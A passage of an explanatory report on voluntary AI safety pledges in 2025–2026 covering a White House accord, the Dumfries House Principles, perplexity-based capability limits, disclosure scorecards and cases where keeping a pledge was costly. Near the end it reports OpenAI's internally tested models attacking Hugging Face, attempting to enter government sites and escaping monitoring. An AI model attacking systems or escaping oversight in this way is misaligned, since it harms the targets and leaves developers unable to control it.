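Meta's part in drafting the accord is a little surprising, because Zuckerberg accepted more in it than Meta had proposed in the policy statement that Pielemeier and colleagues summarised, which did not mention audits. But he conceded nothing on the question that most divided the five developers, since the accord gives no outsider the power to stop a release.

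### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's task force on AI. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a statement the White House published that evening. The statement names SpaceX where the accord named xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies.

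| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Fixed |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Fixed |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Fixed |
| Outside assessment | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Fixed |
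| Outside assessment | Complete the audit | None | Open |
| Board committee | Hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Aimed at |

"Fixed" means only that the companies named a date without qualification. Like the accord, the dates are voluntary, and a company that misses one faces no penalty.

The dates still make the accord much easier to check. Early in January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor and a copy of its roadmap. A company that has neither will be in clear violation, and rivals and critics can respond. The original text contained very few commitments whose violation would be this clear.

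But the fixed dates cover only preparation. A company could meet all of them and reach February with a team, a plan, some standards of its own and an auditor who has not finished any work. The order is also awkward, because the auditor must be in place a month before the minimum standards are. Each company writes those standards for itself, so six companies may end up with six different minimums. Having the board committee meet by the end of January is only an aim, so a company that misses that date will not have broken a promise.

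### Wheeler's objection and the replies

Wheeler objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The text supports his objection at almost every step. The company designs the controls, decides what counts as working as intended, appoints the assessor and reports to its own directors. The December dates moved the schedule forward but left all these choices with the company.

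Zuckerberg's answer, in remarks that Stan quotes, is that the accord was never meant to be the only thing the companies would do. He called it "a start" and said the whole industry could join it. His answer has some support, since the companies did add dates nine weeks later. But an accord that every company can accept will usually require no more than the least willing of them will give, and two of the largest companies in the room still stayed out. If the accord is a start, later versions should require something a company would rather not do, such as publishing its audits or using standards that somebody else has written.

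Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londoño and Wheeler agree about what the accord is but disagree about whether self-regulation is a good goal, largely because they expect different things from a law.

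The administration defends the accord on similar grounds. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Mascellino reports that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Basu summarised the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

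These statements defend the accord, but they also weaken it by easing the pressure on companies to keep their word. The closing passage about future laws means less if nobody in power intends to propose one. The statements also make it harder to argue that the companies signed mainly to forestall a federal law, since the president was not threatening one, though the companies may still have been thinking of state laws or a future Congress. Companies committed to the four layers "regardless" should have little reason to lobby against a bill requiring those layers, unless they object to the penalties or the regulator.

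### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest of the four pledges is also the vaguest. King Charles invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed the pledge with the participants in confidential talks and published it on 4 December.

News reports disagree about whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles have no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement supports Faisal, describing people from these companies as participants who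 contributed and quoting George Osborne of OpenAI as welcoming the result. The difference matters for judging whether a company has broken its word, because a company can welcome principles without promising to follow them.

*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (The New Statesman (Ghana), 2026) sets out all ten principles in full. Several are opinions about AI, such as that it is an essential engine of progress and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Others are broad aims: AI should serve people and the environment, be safe and honest by design, spread its benefits and burdens fairly, and improve work and education. The two on responsibility are that power over AI should not go unaccountable and that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Most of the principles give no way to show that a company has broken them, since even a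 reckless developer can say it believes in prudence.

The text beneath the headings is more useful. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), citing Politico, reports that each principle comes with practical implications, one of which is that a person affected by a very serious decision in health, justice, education or security should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part in it. Anyone affected could check whether such an appeal exists. But a hospital, court or school would usually have to provide it, and the developer that helped draft the principle may have no say.

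Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that Ditchley wanted values and limits against which companies and governments could judge their own choices. The drafters did not set out to write a regulation, so it would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

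In the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, says that putting the principles into practice requires clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and the ability to intervene when something goes wrong. A developer that published the names of those accountable would turn a principle about accountability into a promise that outsiders could check.

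### Could companies agree on a limit to capability?

All four pledges concern how a company behaves while it builds more capable models. In late 2026, some executives began to discuss limits on the models themselves. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Companies can hold one another to such limits, or to the slower progress at the frontier that Amodei called for in September, only if they agree on how to measure them.

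Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

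Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would be a minimum, and a developer whose model fell below it would have to show its safeguards before going further.

Perplexity has advantages as the basis for a pledge. It is a single number, more precise than any threshold in a safety framework. A developer can calculate it quickly, even while training a model, and an outside evaluator with access to the model could repeat the calculation.

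The companies would first need a common test text that all of them can access. OpenAI's published figures, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), measure how well its models predict OpenAI's own code, which its rivals don't have. The companies would also need a common unit, since developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, if one model reads four characters at a time with a perplexity of 16, and another reads two characters at a time with a perplexity of 4, both have a perplexity of 2 per character and predict the text equally well.

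Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised more basic objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), though he also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

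A company near this limit could easily game it by making its model score worse on the test, for example by leaving anything that resembles the test text out of the training data. A secret test would make this harder. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because it can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A developer could stop just short of the limit, then use its computing power for reinforcement learning and end up with a more dangerous model than the limit was supposed to allow.

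Perplexity is a precise measure but only loosely related to danger, while the Seoul thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks concern the danger directly but vary from company to company. Developers could combine the two by agreeing on one set of dangerous-capability tests, with the same pass mark for everyone, and using perplexity as an early sign that a model is due for testing. American companies might also need the government to assure them that antitrust law allows such an agreement.

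Even a perfect measure would show only that a model had reached a limit. Someone would then have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If the developer decided this itself, it could go past each limit as soon as it was satisfied with its own work, just as it can when it sets the threshold.

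## Scorecards of what companies have disclosed

The 2023 White House commitments included no way to check whether companies kept them. Academics and campaign groups have tried to check anyway, mostly by scoring companies on what they publish.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. On each indicator, each of the 16 signatories scored 1 if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator and 0 if it had not, which makes 480 scores in all.

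The researchers used only material that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press coverage. They searched for this material manually and with an AI search tool. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

Two of the four researchers marked everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 76%. All four settled the rest by discussion. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so 76% is roughly midway between guesswork and perfect agreement, though the researchers describe it as substantial agreement. They blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

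One of the indicators comes from the promise to protect model weights, under which companies agreed to set up a robust programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model. To earn the mark, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. The search for evidence produced these results:

- Anthropic's security standard mentions an insider-risk programme, so it received 1.
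- The researchers found no evidence of a programme at OpenAI, so it received 0.
- Salesforce sells tools for detecting insider threats, but nothing showed that it used them to protect its own AI, so it received 0.
- Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, received 1 by default in the detailed notes, because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer.

OpenAI may well have had a programme that it never described, and Palantir may have had none.

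The averages for the eight commitments vary widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% | Many companies earned full marks because their models make neither |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models can do |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
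| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 50% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the mark for sharing with government |
| Red-team testing | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk the commitments list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the mark for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
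| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none earned all three marks |

The average company scored 52% in the full version of the paper and 53% in the results of a shorter version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference. The two figures are only five marks apart, with 251 of 480 in one and 256 in the other. (The abstract of the conference version gives 54%, which does not match its own results.)

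The average for the security of model weights also appears as both 17% and 23%, a difference of three marks. Counting Palantir's three default marks on security in one figure but not the other would explain the difference exactly. The count of eleven companies at zero includes Palantir, so 17% is the figure consistent with that count.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 marks. In the conference version, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off.

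The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 43% or 45%, depending on the version. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for safety practices, averaged 74%, against 39% or 41% for the other companies. The two comparisons are almost the same, because all six forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other company in the July group, scored 37%, below the average for the later signatories.

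Forum membership itself earned marks, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. But those two marks are worth about 7 points, and the gap is more than 30. A more likely explanation is that the forum's members are large developers of general-purpose models, and the White House had their work in mind when it wrote the commitments. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better.

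### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than a single pledge. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts gave nine companies American school grades based on 37 indicators in six areas. They drew on public documents, including news reports, and on an optional company survey. A company's own publications therefore matter less than in the White House study, and bad press can lower its grade. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition.

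Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's score of 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI was 0.02 short of keeping its C+ from the previous edition.

The three leading companies all did best on sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+ and the other two a B-. They did worst on existential safety, which covers preventing catastrophes that could end or permanently damage human civilisation. No company got more than a D+ in that category. So in the reviewers' judgement, a company can be fairly open about its work without having an adequate plan for the worst risks.

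The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

The reviewers do not work for the companies, but some have strong views on regulation. One founded Encode, which lobbies for AI legislation, and the institute organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. A panel with other views might give different grades, especially on existential safety, where experts disagree about how large the danger is.

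### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only openness. It has 100 indicators, which cover how a company builds its models, what they can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. (Stanford University (2025) gives the latest average as 40.)

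*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed the indicators for the first time, adding new ones on data and other subjects and making several harder to satisfy. The 17-point fall therefore does not mean that companies became that much more secretive. But they did cooperate less. Of the companies the researchers approached, 74% agreed to prepare a report on themselves in 2024 and 30% did in 2025. The decline was smaller among the nine companies in both editions, all of which prepared reports in 2024 and all but two of which, Anthropic and Mistral, did so again in 2025.

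IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. Stanford University concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and that the industry as a whole has little incentive to disclose or withhold information. But the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may be asking for this information before they buy.

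### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are simpler to score because they include a promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and still counted twelve in December. The deadline may have hurried some companies, but apparently none of those that missed it had published a framework by December.

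METR's list records whether a document exists, so it included a framework that xAI had labelled a draft. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in February 2025, checking the sixteen original signatories against every component of the promise. It found that most had fallen short, including Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list.

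### Where the scorecards agree

The table sets the results side by side. The Transparency Index column gives ranks or changes where these are more telling than the score.

| | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Transparency Index (Stanford CRFM) | Seoul framework (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | Second of the six companies in all three editions | Published |
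| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | In the bottom two of those six; down 14 points | Published |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) | Nothing for basic model information | Published |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | In the bottom two of those six; down 29 points | Published |
| IBM | 53% | Not graded | 95, the highest | A different kind of document |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Did not sign | D- (0.88) | Not scored | None |
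| Alibaba | Did not sign | D- (0.87) | 26 | Did not sign |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | 14, joint lowest | Published |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) | 32 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | Down 37 points | None |

Anthropic does well on every measure. Mistral does badly on all three measures that cover it. xAI also does badly, except that it has published a framework.

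The scorecards disagree most about OpenAI and IBM. OpenAI publishes a lot about its safety tests, which the White House promises emphasise, but little about its data or the design of its models, which count for much more in the Transparency Index. IBM, by contrast, scored zero in the White House study on red-team testing, the security of model weights and rewards for finding flaws, but a year later it had the highest transparency score ever recorded. Calling either company "transparent" or "responsible" based on one scorecard can mislead readers unless they are told what it measured.

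Agreement between scorecards is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, and modelled one on the other. All four scorecards rely heavily on companies' own documents, so a company with a diligent policy team can score well on several at once.

### Does a low mark mean a broken promise?

The White House scores cannot show whether companies that sign only for the credit keep the promises outsiders can see and neglect the rest. The scores fit that prediction, with 64% for public reports and 17% for the security of model weights. But because the scorecard is based on disclosure, it would show the same pattern if every company protected its models perfectly and told nobody how.

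The scores are better evidence of whether a company kept its promise when the promise included publishing something. A company that promised a public report and published none did not do what it promised. The scores are nearly as reliable for rewards for finding flaws, since a reward scheme can hardly attract outsiders who have never heard of it. Eight companies scored zero on these rewards, which is more troubling than the larger number that scored zero on security.

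Wang and colleagues accept that, apart from the promise on public reports, companies never promised to publish proof of what they had done. They defend their method because the companies made their promises in public and said they supported transparency. They also consider it fair to use only the companies' own publications, because this gives each company control over its score.

Secrecy about security can be prudent, because a detailed account of how a company guards its models would help a thief. The researchers reply that at least one company earned each of the three security marks, so the others could probably disclose as much without harm. This is convincing for simple facts, such as whether an insider-threat programme exists, but less so for the details that matter for safety, which an outsider would need to judge whether the programme works.

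The scorers' choices also affect the results. Wang and colleagues took their indicators from the text of the commitments, but they decided how many to use for each promise. They used seven for public reporting and three for the security of model weights. If all eight promises counted equally, the average score would fall from 52% to 48%, although the same six companies would still score highest. Four of Palantir's eleven marks are for labelling audio and images, which its models do not produce.

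The researchers were also stricter on some indicators than on others. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI earned no mark for it because the description mentioned what AI can do but not its nature, limits or effects. Meta earned the mark for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect, and they question whether promises as vague as "protecting children" mean much.

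The researchers defend yes-or-no marks on the grounds that narrow questions leave less to the scorer's judgement. They admit that such marks lose information, but they published their reasons for all 480, so critics can dispute the marks or combine them differently.

### The missing comparison group

Even if all 16 signatories had kept every promise, that would not show that the pledge was the reason, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. The pollution studies, by contrast, could compare members of a programme with similar companies outside it. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have measured the pledge's effect, but they recommend that signatories publish a report after about six months on what they did for each promise, partly to show which actions they would not have taken without the pledge.

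The AI Safety Index does include companies that did not join the White House commitments. Its top four companies all joined, and none of its bottom five did. The pledge may not explain this difference, because the administration mostly approached established American companies, and the bottom five are all either Chinese or newer than the top four. Anthropic's founders had also made safety the company's stated purpose two years before it signed the commitments.

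The Seoul commitments allow a slightly better comparison, because some of the low-scoring companies signed and others did not. Among the bottom five, the three signatories (Z.ai, xAI and Mistral) average 0.62, and the two non-signatories (Alibaba and DeepSeek) average 0.67. Five companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that signing made the low-scoring companies more careful.

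### Newer evidence on how models behave

The White House study is almost two years out of date. Many of OpenAI's marks rest on its report on o1, a 2024 model no longer near the frontier. The Midas Project's check is nearly as old, and METR's count and the Transparency Index are a year old. The AI Safety Index is the most recent, and even it came out before the companies signed the 2026 accord. Nobody has repeated the White House study, and in a new edition it would be hard to separate the pledge's effect from that of California's SB 53.

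*Silent Revision* (2026) examines how often developers change their safety frameworks without the public notice that the Seoul commitments require.

Other researchers have begun to test the models themselves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that a company's grade does not certify how safely its models perform in use. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. A company cannot improve its result by writing a better policy, although it could train a model to do well on the public evaluations.

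A day later, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Models with openly downloadable weights did worst, but in the Transparency Index, companies that release their weights scored higher on average than those that do not. The two measures cover different companies and models, but they suggest that buyers should not treat a developer's openness as a sign that its models are safe.

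Tests of this kind can show that a model ignores its developer's published rules, but not how well the developer protects the model's weights, what it told the government, or whether anyone tested the model before staff began using it.

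## Cases in which an AI company's promise became costly

Most marks on the scorecards are for things a company can do easily, such as publishing a document. A promise shows more about a company when keeping it means giving up computing power, delaying a product or letting a rival get ahead. Several developers have faced that choice since 2023. Some kept their promises, some were late, and some changed what they had promised.

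### Promises with a number or a date

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company's announcement, contains two versions of a promise to provide computing power, or "compute". At the top, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", meaning the new team. Further down, it said it would use the 20% over four years on the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on.

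Even the team did not know what the 20% meant. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody told them whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. OpenAI also based the 20% on the computing power it had in July 2023, and its total kept growing. If the total had grown tenfold by 2025, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been only 0.5% of the new total.

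Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the 2023 amount, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

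OpenAI told US senators in the summer of 2024 that its promise had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping the promise. The first version of the promise contradicts this account, and the second only partly supports it, because aligning superintelligence is a much narrower subject than safety. On the most generous reading, the four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI broke its word. Proof would also require a record of how OpenAI has used its computing power, and OpenAI never promised to publish one.

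Under the 2023 White House commitments, Google had promised to publish a report on each significant new model. On 25 March 2025, when several rivals were about to release models, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But the commitment had no exception for experiments, and within days anyone could use the model for free. After criticism in the press, Google published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks late. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments as well, but it faced no formal penalty.

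xAI missed a date that it had chosen itself. It met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 with a draft framework, which applied only to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. That period ended on 10 May. xAI let the date pass without explanation, released its Grok 4 model in July and published the finished framework on 20 August. The Midas Project had drawn attention to the missed date, and some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report.

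The EU's requirement that frontier developers adopt such a policy also came into force in August 2025, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). xAI may have finished its framework because of the embarrassment, the law or both.

### Safeguards that companies paid for

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The third, ASL-3, mainly addresses the risk that a model could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

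In May 2025 Anthropic wanted to release Claude Opus 4 but could not determine whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. They included classifiers, separate AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) describes the costs as reasonable but gives no figure. A research version of such filters, which the company described in January 2025, added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

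This is the best example of a promise changing what a company did. Anthropic reports that it developed the classifiers to comply with its policy, and it kept its promise on weapons by using them when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive. But on 14 May, eight days before the release, it revised the policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. This made its promise on theft easier to keep just before that promise took effect.

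A company can also make such a sacrifice without having promised anything. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that did not sign the Seoul commitments, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking.

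Moonshot had a particular reason to act during training because it planned to let anyone download the model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that the developer of a closed model can suspend an account used in an attack, but nobody can do this once anyone can download a model.

American developers have restricted hacking ability too. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this, and the company gave up sales to everyone else. Other restrictions were not voluntary. Platformer reports that the Trump administration required developers to limit models' hacking ability as a condition of release.

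Such limits also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead. A company that restricts a dangerous model may therefore act responsibly and still leave some people less safe, so its conduct is harder to judge than that of a company that publishes a report late.

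### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, implied a much more expensive promise. If the company's progress outran its safety measures, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version was still firm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

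Version 3.0 replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter measures are now mostly recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but says these goals are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

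- *The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous.* Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had appeared.
- *Governments had not acted.* Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to introduce safeguards together. Instead, politicians had turned to competitiveness and growth.
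- *One company could not meet the highest requirements alone.* Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company also named "heightened competition".

The third reason is the most persuasive, but it is also an argument for the original promise. If Anthropic could not protect a very dangerous model, the old policy required it not to build one. By keeping that promise, Anthropic might have lost its place at the frontier, and judging by Gan's model, one company's restraint would have achieved only part of what a common rule could. Anthropic decided not to take that risk for a partial benefit. It made this decision before it reached the higher levels,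 so it never broke the old promise by training a model it prohibited.

Observers disagree about whether Anthropic broke its promise. The employee who led the rewriting argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions mentioned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that a promise conditional on rivals' behaviour is very different from an unconditional one, and that Anthropic could have included the condition from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the commitment broken,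 and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless.

The policy's text supports Anthropic, but the impression it gave supports the critics and matters more here, because a promise to pause is useful mainly if competitors and governments believe it.

Anthropic deserves credit for rewriting the promise openly. It considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could comply easily, which would have attracted far less attention, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the policy's purpose. Version 3.0 of the policy also contains some new promises that outsiders can check, including a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, a review by outside experts.

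### What existing promises covered in the 2026 test incidents

The incidents of 2026 tested companies' promises in a way none of them had planned. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that Hugging Face reported July's attack to the police before it knew that models in OpenAI's internal tests were behind it, and that the immediate consequences were limited. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

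Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents. Yang (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation for the Chinese site DoNews, reports that OpenAI had the most, with more than ten cases of worrying behaviour, including attempts to enter US government agencies' websites.

The companies' promises covered very little of this. The White House commitment on testing applied to major public releases, but OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack only for internal research. The commitment on security covered the theft of models but not attacks by them. Under OpenAI's own framework, the strictest duties during development depended on how capable the company rated its own models.

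OpenAI was keeping a promise to measure whether its models could carry out serious cyberattacks. According to its technical report, it had switched off certain safeguards for these tests so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI also found that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had applied its protections at release, where its public promises were strongest, and left a gap earlier in the process.

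Anthropic had at least identified part of the problem. In February it published example goals that included keeping central records of its development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". These were goals rather than commitments, and Anthropic had incidents of its own that year.

Two OpenAI employees had also emailed executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the story's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said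 that the company added no precautions. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company takes every safety report seriously but needs to improve faster.

The New York Times saw the emails, but the claim that nothing changed is supported only by the employees' account. Better monitoring also might not have stopped the attack. Even so, the emails are rare evidence of how executives weighed a safety concern against a release date.

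The companies made new promises afterwards and kept at least one. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published it on 26 August, alongside an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The investigation was unflattering, and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes several missed chances to notice the activity. In September the 2026 accord addressed the gap in the earlier pledges by adding a clause on hacking.

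### OpenAI's promise to halt

The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI should already have halted development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it, and those of a Critical model while still developing it. Roughly, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Platformer quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at this level until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

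Some outside experts argued that the attack on Hugging Face met the definition. OpenAI did not answer Platformer's question about this, and told Fortune that it was conducting a review. In August it gave a partial answer, saying it had rated as High its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. It said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part, was Critical.

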